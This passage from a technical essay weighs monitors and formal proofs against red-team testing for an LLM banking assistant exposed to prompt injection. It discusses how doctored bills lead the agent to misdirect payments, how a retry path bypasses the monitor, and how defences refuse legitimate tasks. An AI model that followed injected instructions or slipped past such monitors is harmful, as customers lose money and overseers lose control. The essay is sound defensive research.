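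The bank can use such a model and keep its proof if the model can only add refusals, because an extra refusal cannot break an invariant such as "no payment goes to an unlisted account". If the model could also overrule the monitor, the proof would hold only as long as the model never made a mistake.

### Tasks that CaMeL leaves unfinished

Extra refusals also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and the reduction varies widely even for a single defence. In the original evaluation by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, an agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Other teams have since measured much larger losses with CaMeL.

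Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the sixteen banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and on:

| Model | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with the checks off, and in none of the 588 that finished with them on. On this list of attacks, the checks stopped fewer than 1 in 100 and lowered the task completion rate by about 30 percentage points. They had few attacks left to stop because CaMeL's separation of plan and data had already defeated most. By Garby and colleagues' count, 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack require a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain.

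The checks can still be useful. The attacks were fixed texts, and an attacker who knew the plan would aim at payments it already included. The estimates are also rough, because they cover only sixteen tasks and come from a team that had built a competing system.

Some of the loss may come from the tasks themselves. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks for TypeGuard, a defence written in Haskell. It completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers say many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If they are right, a better monitor could not allow those tasks without also allowing attacks.

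CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when it has no policies and therefore refuses nothing. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of CaMeL agents without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures arose because the planning model committed to a program before seeing any data. For example, if a bill turns out to refer to a second file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

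Ma and colleagues found the largest losses in task completion. They ran 7,545 attack cases per model across the four environments of AgentDojo and the three of AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo with longer tasks where outside instructions are sometimes useful. CaMeL completed 42.2 per cent of the user tasks with Qwen3-235B and 25.8 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7, while the undefended agent completed about 62 per cent with either model.

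These averages combine very different results on the two benchmarks. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either model. On AgentDojo, pooling the published figures gives CaMeL a completion rate of about 67 per cent with Qwen3-235B, against 65 without a defence, and about 41 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7, against 72. Much of the failure on AgentDyn is probably because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, while the next step in those tasks often depends on what the agent finds. The zeros might also be due to missing descriptions of what the tools return. CaMeL's planning model must write code for results it has not seen, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions for every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

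A single completion figure for CaMeL therefore means little without the model, the tasks and the policy settings.

### Tether's false alarms

Tether blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. The rate was 2.3 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 per cent on LinuxArena. Sistla and colleagues sort the 74 by cause:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file, such as `/etc/passwd`, which the task had not requested | 50 |
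| The agent read a file marked Secret or Sensitive, typically while searching the whole disk | 17 |
| The agent contacted a host that the task had not declared | 7 |

The team considers it correct to refuse the unrequested edits and the undeclared hosts. That is partly reasonable, because an agent that changes the list of user accounts without being asked should be checked. But some of those edits were a side effect of installing a package, and the person waiting for the package would call the refusal a mistake.

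The searches are harder to fix. A command such as `grep -r` over the whole disk opens every file, including the secret ones, even if it prints nothing from them. Tether monitors only the system calls, so it has to treat the agent as having read the secrets.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so the agent could not respond to a refusal, and the 4.7 per cent does not measure how many tasks would fail. A live agent might have searched a smaller folder and finished the job, or it might have given up.

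### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 4.7 per cent sounds low, but most alarms would still be false in ordinary use. Let π be the share of runs that are attacks, r the share of attacks that the monitor blocks, and f the share of harmless runs that it blocks. Among all the runs it blocks, the share that are attacks is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 are attacks. At Tether's measured rates, the monitor would block all 10, along with about 465 of the 9,990 harmless runs, so only about 2 per cent of the runs it blocked would be attacks. In the benchmark, the figure was 82 per cent (344 of 418), only because the test contained one attack for every five harmless runs.

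Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which Axelsson described in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection. At this attack rate, the monitor could block only about 1 in 1,000 harmless runs if half of its alarms are to be real.

Deterministic rules make repeated false alarms easier to remove. If every installation of a certain package triggers the same refusal, one exemption prevents all of those refusals. But each exemption makes the rules more permissive, and an attacker may be able to use it.

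The other common suggestion is to ask the user. TypeGuard's designers propose this for tasks that their policies block, and Sistla and colleagues say that Tether could ask instead of refusing. In the example above, users would face 475 questions, and approving every one would be right 98 per cent of the time. They would tend to get used to approving, and so approve the 2 per cent they should refuse. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless approver for Progent who accepted every request for wider permissions, and a busy customer may behave the same way.

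The customer may also know no more than the assistant does, and if the doctored bill has convinced her, she will confirm the payment. To be useful, a confirmation question must be asked rarely and include the fact that reveals the attack. "Pay 400 to the man who sold you a bicycle in March?" is much better than "Confirm payment of 400?" because it tells her who would receive the money.

### When refusals help the agent finish

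A monitor can also help an agent complete more tasks. When Reddy and colleagues put their hand-written checks in front of the tools for τ²-bench's airline tasks, task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent.

Without a check, the airline tools will cancel a booking even when the fare rules forbid it. The correct outcome of that task is an unchanged booking, so cancelling both breaks the policy and fails the task. If the check refuses the call, the booking stays unchanged, and the model can use the reason returned with the refusal to explain the rule to the customer or look for a change that the policy allows.

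An agent that obeys an injection may abandon the user's request, and refusing the injected action can return it to that request. In tests by Ma and colleagues with Qwen3-235B, the agent under attack completed about 65 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 71 per cent with MetaPermit. On AgentDyn's longer tasks, however, the agent completed 9 to 19 per cent with MetaPermit, compared with 45 to 69 per cent without a defence.

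Whether refusals help depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. Blocking a call does no harm if the call would have spoiled the task, but if the call was a necessary step, the task fails unless there is another permitted way to do it. Yin's hardening prompt is the extreme case of a defence that offers no other way. In his main test, it stopped every attack and every harmless scenario.

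### What to report

Because an agent that does nothing lets no attack succeed, Ma and colleagues also report the share of attack runs in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed. If U is 1 for a completed task and A is 1 for a successful attack, and both are 0 otherwise, this share over N runs is

Σ U(1 − A) / N.

The paper calls this the Secure-Usable rate. The table below breaks down the attack runs with Qwen3-235B across all seven environments. The CaMeL row is approximate because it combines separately published rates.

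| Defence | Safe and completed | Attack succeeded | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| CaMeL | about 42% | 0.5% | about 57.5% |
| MetaPermit | 50.1% | 0% | 49.9% |

CaMeL and MetaPermit look almost equal if we compare only their attack success rates, but MetaPermit finished noticeably more work. If we compare only the share of runs that were both safe and completed, MetaPermit looks no better than having no defence, even though more than a quarter of the attacks on the undefended agent succeeded. That share counts a stolen payment and an unpaid bill as the same kind of failure, so it has to be reported with the attack success rate.

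Both figures describe runs under attack, but most of the bank's runs will be ordinary ones, so the bank should also report how many tasks the assistant completes when it is not under attack, with and without the monitor. In the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, NOMOS cut attack success by 46.5 percentage points and task completion without an attack by 8.4 points. If those differences held in a bank where one request in 1,000 is an attack, the monitor would, on average, prevent about 0.5 successful attacks and leave about 84 more tasks unfinished per 1,000 requests.

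On those figures, the monitor is worth having if one theft is worse than about 180 unfinished tasks. The number 180 is very rough because it is based on only sixteen user tasks. A bank would probably accept that trade-off, since a customer can pay a bill herself in a few minutes if the monitor blocks the payment, but may never recover stolen money. The operator of an agent that only tidies calendars might not accept it.

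## Combining a proof with red-team results

The bank's auditor wants a single statement about the assistant, but the bank has two very different kinds of evidence, counts from trials and a theorem about the monitor. The bank can't average them, and to combine them it must first divide the possible harm according to how it could happen.

Out-of-scope harm occurs even when the monitor works as intended. Examples include the bicycle seller's doctored bill and an answer that gives the customer a swindler's phone number. Only sampling can show how often such harm occurs.

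Harm inside scope comes from an action that the monitor could have recognised and should have refused. If assumptions A1 to A5 all hold, the theorem rules this out, so at least one of them must have failed. For a single request,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm outside scope) + P(an assumption fails) × P(harm inside scope, given that an assumption fails).

When the rules allow a harmful call, it can be hard to classify the harm as inside or outside scope. One test is whether a better rule, using only data the monitor already has, could have refused the call without also refusing honest customers. A rule that checked for a confirmation could have refused the attacker's `add_payee` call. That rule was missing, so A4 failed and the harm was inside scope. No such rule could have refused the payment to the bicycle seller, so that harm was outside scope.

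Each test result then bears on a particular part of the sum:

| Test result | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The model proposes a forbidden call and the monitor refuses it | The unsafe proposal rate |
| A forbidden call inside scope runs | A1 to A5, at least one of which must be false |
| The attacker succeeds using only calls that the rules rightly allow, or only text | The rate of harm outside scope |
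| The monitor times out during an attack | A1 to A5, unless the system refuses whatever it could not check |

When Sistla and colleagues tested Tether, they cautiously scored a run as allowed if the tracing timed out.

Pooling these results into one rate can understate the risk, because the rate depends on how the red team divides its attacks. Suppose the red team makes 500 attacks on the bank assistant. In 400 of them it tries to get money to unlisted accounts, and all 400 fail. In the other 100 it uses misleading bills that break no rule, and 6 succeed. The pooled attack success rate is 1.2 per cent. If the team had made 100 attacks of the first kind and 400 of the second, the rate would have been about 4.8 per cent. A real attacker would use only the kind that works, and would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

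A pooled rate would be even more misleading if it included a single success inside scope. One success in 500 attempts gives a rate of 0.2 per cent, but an attacker could repeat that success at will.

### How far testing can go

If its targets are modest, the bank can ignore the theorem and sample both kinds of harm. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers random testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, if the tests match real use.

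Testing cannot practically measure much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

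The two NASA researchers also checked whether a record of repairs could shorten the wait. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They allow one exception for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

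The bank can test the monitor quickly by having a test program send it millions of calls without running a language model, much as Cedar's developers do. A trial of the whole assistant is far slower, because the model has to read a bill and act on it.

### A fallible channel and one that may be perfect

Engineers who need lower failure rates often use two systems, or channels, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same demands, because some demands are hard for everyone. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands therefore tend to fail together more often than once in a million.

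Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would claim that it had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

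Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the share of demands on which A fails, and let pB be the probability that B has any flaw at all. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
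4. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, and it is the same for every demand. Once pA and pB are known, it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply, and the system fails on at most pA × pB of demands.

Two fallible channels don't permit the fourth step, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is a hard one.

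B either has a flaw or it doesn't, so pB needs interpretation. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that comparable developers might have written for the same job using the same methods. pB is the share of those programs that have a flaw.

They extend the result to systems in which one channel does the work and a monitor checks it. For an agent, the model is channel A, and it "fails" when it proposes a forbidden action. Channel B is the monitor, including its rules, labels and connection to the tools. If the model proposed a forbidden action in 6 per cent of trials and the monitor had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the bound on executed violations would be 0.6 per cent.

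A "perfect" channel here is one that meets the requirements it should have had, including any that nobody wrote down, which is a stronger condition than being proved correct. But even a perfect monitor can check for the wrong condition. In 1997, the main displays on American Airlines Flight 903 went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft really was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor classified that rate as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset.

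In Littlewood and Rushby's view, the monitor worked as designed, but the roll rate was a poor indicator of faulty data. They argue that an indicator's quality varies from one demand to the next, so it has to be measured as a rate. The bank's list of payees is also an indicator, since it stands in for the payments the customer wants. Cases where the list is wrong belong in the sampled part of the risk.

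### When an attacker controls the proposals

The fourth step assumes that demands are independent of B's flaws. An attacker who has found a flaw in the monitor will write bills meant to make the model propose the very call the monitor mishandles. The model's average proposal rate of 6 per cent is a poor guide to how often the attacker will succeed.

The safe value for the first factor is then 1, so the bound is pB alone. Rushby reaches the same bound for a single program by assuming that an imperfect program always fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports setting the factor to 1, because it treats the model as untrusted and makes no assumption about its resistance to manipulation. The value is also plausible, since in Yin's tests an attacker who rewrote his injections seven times got the model to propose the harmful call in 83 per cent of scenarios.

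A pB of 10 per cent means there is a 90 per cent chance that no attack inside scope can succeed, and a 10 per cent chance that there is a flaw which anybody who finds it can use repeatedly. It does not mean that one attack in ten succeeds. If 10,000 doctored bills arrive in a year, the expected number of successes is at most 1,000, but the bank should plan for both of the likely outcomes, which are no successes at all or, once attackers learn of a flaw, a very large number.

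A model that resists injections still reduces accidents on ordinary requests and stops attackers who put in little effort. But the bank can't count on that resistance in a bound that has to hold against a skilled attacker.

### Doubts that go together

For ordinary requests, the product is still useful, but the bank is uncertain about pA and pB, and its beliefs about them may be correlated. If the same people wrote the system prompt and the rules, misreading one clause could cause errors in both.

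Suppose the bank thinks two situations equally likely. In the first, its staff understood the policy, pA is 2 per cent and pB is 1 per cent. In the second, they misunderstood it, pA is 10 per cent and pB is 19 per cent. The average of pA is 6 per cent and the average of pB is 10 per cent, and multiplying these gives 0.6 per cent. But the product of pA and pB is 0.02 per cent in the first situation and 1.9 per cent in the second, for an average of 0.96 per cent. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the risk by more than a third.

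Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common cause has spoiled both channels, in which case they assume that the system always fails. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB are now the average beliefs if there is no common cause. With their illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so improving either channel could at best halve the total. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which has a similar effect.

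Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) offer a method that needs no estimate of C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the bank is 95 per cent confident that pA is below one value and 90 per cent confident that pB is below another, it can be at least 85 per cent confident that the failure rate is below the product of the two values.

Against a skilled attacker the problem disappears, because with the first factor fixed at 1 there is only one uncertain number left.

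### What clean runs add

Trials can change the bank's belief about the monitor. Let p be the probability, before any trials, that the monitor is perfect, so p = 1 − pB. Let q be the chance that a single trial ends in an executed violation inside scope if the monitor is imperfect. A perfect monitor always passes n independent trials, while an imperfect one passes them all with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the monitor is perfect after n clean trials is

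p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n).

With p = 0.5, q = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.95. That is an impressive gain from a few hundred trials, but it depends on q, which nobody knows. The table keeps p at 0.5 and n at 300 and varies q:

| q, if the monitor is imperfect | Probability that it is perfect, after 300 clean trials | Expected violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.4% | 77% | 9.2 in 10,000 |
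| 0.1% | 57% | 4.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 51% | 0.5 in 10,000 |

The last column is the remaining probability of imperfection multiplied by q. It is highest in the middle of the range because a flaw that caused frequent violations would probably have shown up in 300 trials, and one that causes very few does little damage.

The bank can therefore avoid guessing q by taking whichever value gives the worst result. The expected violation rate after n clean trials is

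(1 − p) q (1 − q)^n / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 300, the expected rate peaks at about 1.3 in 10,000, when q is about 0.35 per cent. Spreading the belief over several values of q can't produce a higher figure. The worst case rises to about 9.3 in 10,000 if p is 0.5, and about 37 in 10,000 if p is 0.1.

The zero-failure bound for the same 300 trials is 1 per cent. It is a 95 per cent upper limit, whereas 1.3 in 10,000 is an average over the bank's beliefs, so the two aren't directly comparable. The average is lower mainly because the bank started out 90 per cent sure that the monitor was perfect.

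The conservative figure also applies only if the trials resemble real use, and attacks keep changing. Against an attacker, the bank needs the probability that a flaw exists, however rarely ordinary trials would hit it. The worst case is a tiny q, where 300 clean trials barely change the probability of perfection, as the second column of the table shows. To claim more, the bank would have to show that its red team hits any existing flaw with at least some minimum probability per attempt, and a low Good–Turing estimate doesn't establish that.

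### Where the starting probability comes from

An auditor is bound to ask where p came from, because so much depends on it. Littlewood and Rushby think probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for simple, heavily analysed software, but they admit there is "no experience" in assessing them.

Aviation standards show how loosely development methods can be connected to failure rates. The DO-178B guidelines for aircraft software set 57 objectives for developers at Level C and 65 at Level B. Rushby associates Level C with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and Level B with 1 in 10 million, and asks why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times safer. The best answer is the record of aircraft that have flown with such software for decades, but monitors for agents have no comparable record.

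In the nearest evidence from other verified software, Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three of the verified distributed systems they examined. If a bank treated its monitor as a fourth system of the same kind, a simple rule for small samples (add one to the successes and two to the trials) would give p = 1/5. That is probably too pessimistic, because a monitor with four tools is much simpler than a distributed database and some of those bugs would have been harmless in a bank. Still, the finding makes 0.9 look optimistic for a first version.

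A machine-checked proof raises p by excluding errors in the reasoning from the rules to the invariants. It does less to prevent wrong requirements, which Rushby writes seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. Errors can also enter when someone writes the requirements as formulas. If two of the formulas contradict each other, a proof checker will accept a proof of any claim.

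The bank can at least make its guess open to criticism by separately estimating the probability that each of A1 to A5 fails. The probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of these five probabilities, even if the failures are correlated. An auditor can then challenge each estimate instead of a single figure for "perfection".

The word "perfect" may also be too strong. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the analysis to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

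### After a bypass and a repair

Suppose the first 250 trials are clean, but in the 251st the assistant sends money to an unlisted account because the payment tool retries automatically when the network drops, and the retry bypasses the monitor. The probability that this monitor is perfect is now zero, whatever p was and however many clean trials came before.

The bank routes retries through the monitor and runs 300 more trials, all clean. In the formulas, n is now 300, because the earlier trials tested a program with a bypass that anybody could use. Pooling all the trials would give one failure in 551, a rate that describes neither the old program nor the repaired one. The bank also needs a new estimate of p. It could well be lower than the first, because although the repair removed one flaw, the bank has learned that its staff overlook flaws of this kind.

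It also has to rerun the proof. Suppose the monitor marks a confirmation as used when it allows a payment. After the repair, the monitor refuses legitimate retries because the first attempt used up the confirmation. An engineer fixes this by changing the monitor so that it no longer marks confirmations as used. One customer confirmation of a payment of 600 now covers any number of payments of that amount. The old theorem, that every payment above 500 has its own confirmation, is false for the new program, and the proof checker will reject it.

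Rerunning only the proof would miss faults outside the rules, like those that the red team found in Tether's tracer.

Old attacks make good regression tests, so the bank should rerun all of them. But they shouldn't count towards n, because the engineers have seen them and may have repaired the program to block those specific attacks. New attacks by people who haven't seen the repair are better evidence.

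### Whether a proof makes sampling inside scope redundant

Some people would stop sampling inside the proof's scope once the proof is complete. The theorem covers every call any model could propose, so another refused payment to an unlisted account adds no evidence. Littlewood and Rushby describe machine-checked proofs as "uniformly credible" across all cases. On this view, the red team should spend its time on harm outside that scope, which the proof doesn't cover, and engineers should check the five assumptions one by one.

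Others reply that people doubt the proof's assumptions, not the theorem, and that only trials of the whole system test all the assumptions together, including those nobody thought to list. The evidence favours this side. All 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the proved protocols. A proof about the rules would also have missed the unguarded retry in the example above, which an engineer might never have thought to check.

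The first group is right that most trials inside scope are badly designed. Running the model hundreds of times to have it propose the same forbidden payment is a slow way to test one line of code. A script can send that call directly, along with thousands of others. The slower trials of the whole system should vary what the script can't, such as network failures, long sessions, several customers at once, and handovers between programs. Testers should judge these trials by the payment ledger, not the monitor's log.

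Neither the proof nor the red-team results can establish a failure rate of one in a billion for the bank. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that sampling can't establish a rate that low, and the common-cause term C limits how much a proof can add.

### A recent combined bound

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, combine a provable term and a measured one in a different way. They study agents that work through a series of tasks unattended and carry memory from one task to the next. Their program, LoopHarness, surrounds such an agent and can halt it. They set an upper limit on the total number of unauthorised irreversible actions, such as transfers and deletions, that the agent takes before LoopHarness halts it.

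Let m be the largest number of irreversible actions that the agent can take in one round of work. The expected total is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that fixed rules can recognise as unauthorised from the record of the run. LoopHarness counts these actions and halts the agent when the count reaches a budget B. It checks the count only after each task, so the agent may exceed B by up to m − 1. No language model is involved in any of these steps, so the limit holds even if the model that checks the agent's work helps the attacker. The limit requires that every irreversible action passes through one gate and that nothing resets the counter.

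The term m/δ covers actions that the rules accept although the owner would forbid them. For these actions, LoopHarness depends on a checker that includes a language model. It assumes that the checker raises an alarm with probability at least δ in any round containing such an action. The average wait for an alarm is then at most 1/δ such rounds, with at most m actions in each.

If B is 3, m is 2 and δ is 0.5, the bound is 8 actions. If δ is 0.05, it is 44. The bound does not grow with the length of the run, which is an advantage over a failure rate per task. But it only limits the average damage and does not rule damage out. δ is also hard to establish, because it is a minimum that has to hold for every history an attacker could create, and a high average detection rate in tests doesn't show that it does.

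In the main test, with 1,000 attacked runs for each configuration, attacks succeeded in 0.1 per cent of runs with LoopHarness and in 88.4 to 97.6 per cent with the simpler defences. Wu and colleagues aimed each of the five kinds of attack at one component of their own system, and removing that component let nearly all attacks of that kind through. So the test shows that each component stops the attacks aimed at it, but it reveals little about δ for attacks that no component was designed to stop. The protection can also keep the agent from finishing its work, because some warnings permanently tighten its restrictions. In a test of that effect, the agent never completed a full list of tasks.

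### An assurance argument for the bank assistant

The bank can now put its evidence together. Every input below is invented, and the rest follows by arithmetic.

The claim inside scope is that no run of the assistant pays an account that the customer has not approved, pays more than 500 without a confirmation of that payment, or emails account data to anyone but the account holder. Lean has checked the proof for the current rules, and it depends on A1 to A5:

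| Assumption | Evidence | Remaining doubt (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A1: every action passes the monitor | Testers tried forbidden calls by every known route, and the ledger matches the log | 2% |
| A2: the monitor translates effects faithfully | There are only four tools, and testers compared each call with its effect | 1% |
| A3: labels and records are correct | Staff compared a sample of confirmations with what customers had pressed | 3% |
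| A4: the rules express what the bank wants | A hazard analysis, and fraud managers' verdicts on 200 sample calls | 3% |
| A5: the running configuration is the proved one | Nightly fingerprints and a forbidden one-penny payment | 1% |

The doubts add up to 10 per cent, so p is at least 0.9. Since the last repair, the bank has also run 300 trials on ordinary requests and found no harm of any kind. Its red-team results, described earlier, also date from after that repair. None of the 400 attacks inside scope succeeded, and 6 of the 100 outside it did.

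| Kind of harm | Ordinary requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inside scope | Expected rate of at most 1.3 in 10,000 | At most a 10% chance that a usable flaw exists |
| Outside scope | At most 1%, with 95% confidence | 6% measured, and at most 11.5% with 95% confidence |

The red team's 400 failed attempts don't reduce the 10 per cent chance that a flaw exists, because the bank can't show that the team would have hit a rare one. The bank limits the damage instead. Payments through the assistant can't exceed 200,000 a day in total, and every night a separate program compares the ledger with customers' approvals. If that program catches a theft with a probability of at least 0.8 each night, thefts continue for at most 1.25 days on average before the bank switches payments off. The expected loss if there is a flaw is then at most 250,000, and multiplying by the 10 per cent chance gives an overall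 expected loss of at most 25,000.

To estimate the harm outside the proof's scope, suppose that 2,000 misleading bills arrive in a year and that each successful one costs 400. The expected annual loss is 48,000 at the measured success rate and 92,000 at the upper limit of that rate. Both figures assume that real attackers are about as good as the red team.

On these numbers, the bank should work next on the harm that no rule can catch, perhaps by naming the payee in every confirmation question. An auditor who thinks the monitor has only an even chance of being perfect (p = 0.5) would disagree, because the expected loss inside scope would then rise to 125,000. The next step would instead be to look for flaws in the monitor or lower the daily limit. The disagreement is about the five doubts in the first table, so only better evidence about them can settle it.

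The argument also needs to state when it expires. A new model invalidates the trial figures, and a new tool or a changed rule invalidates both the figures and the proof. If the assistant makes even one payment to an unapproved account, the bank has to withdraw the in-scope claim the same day.
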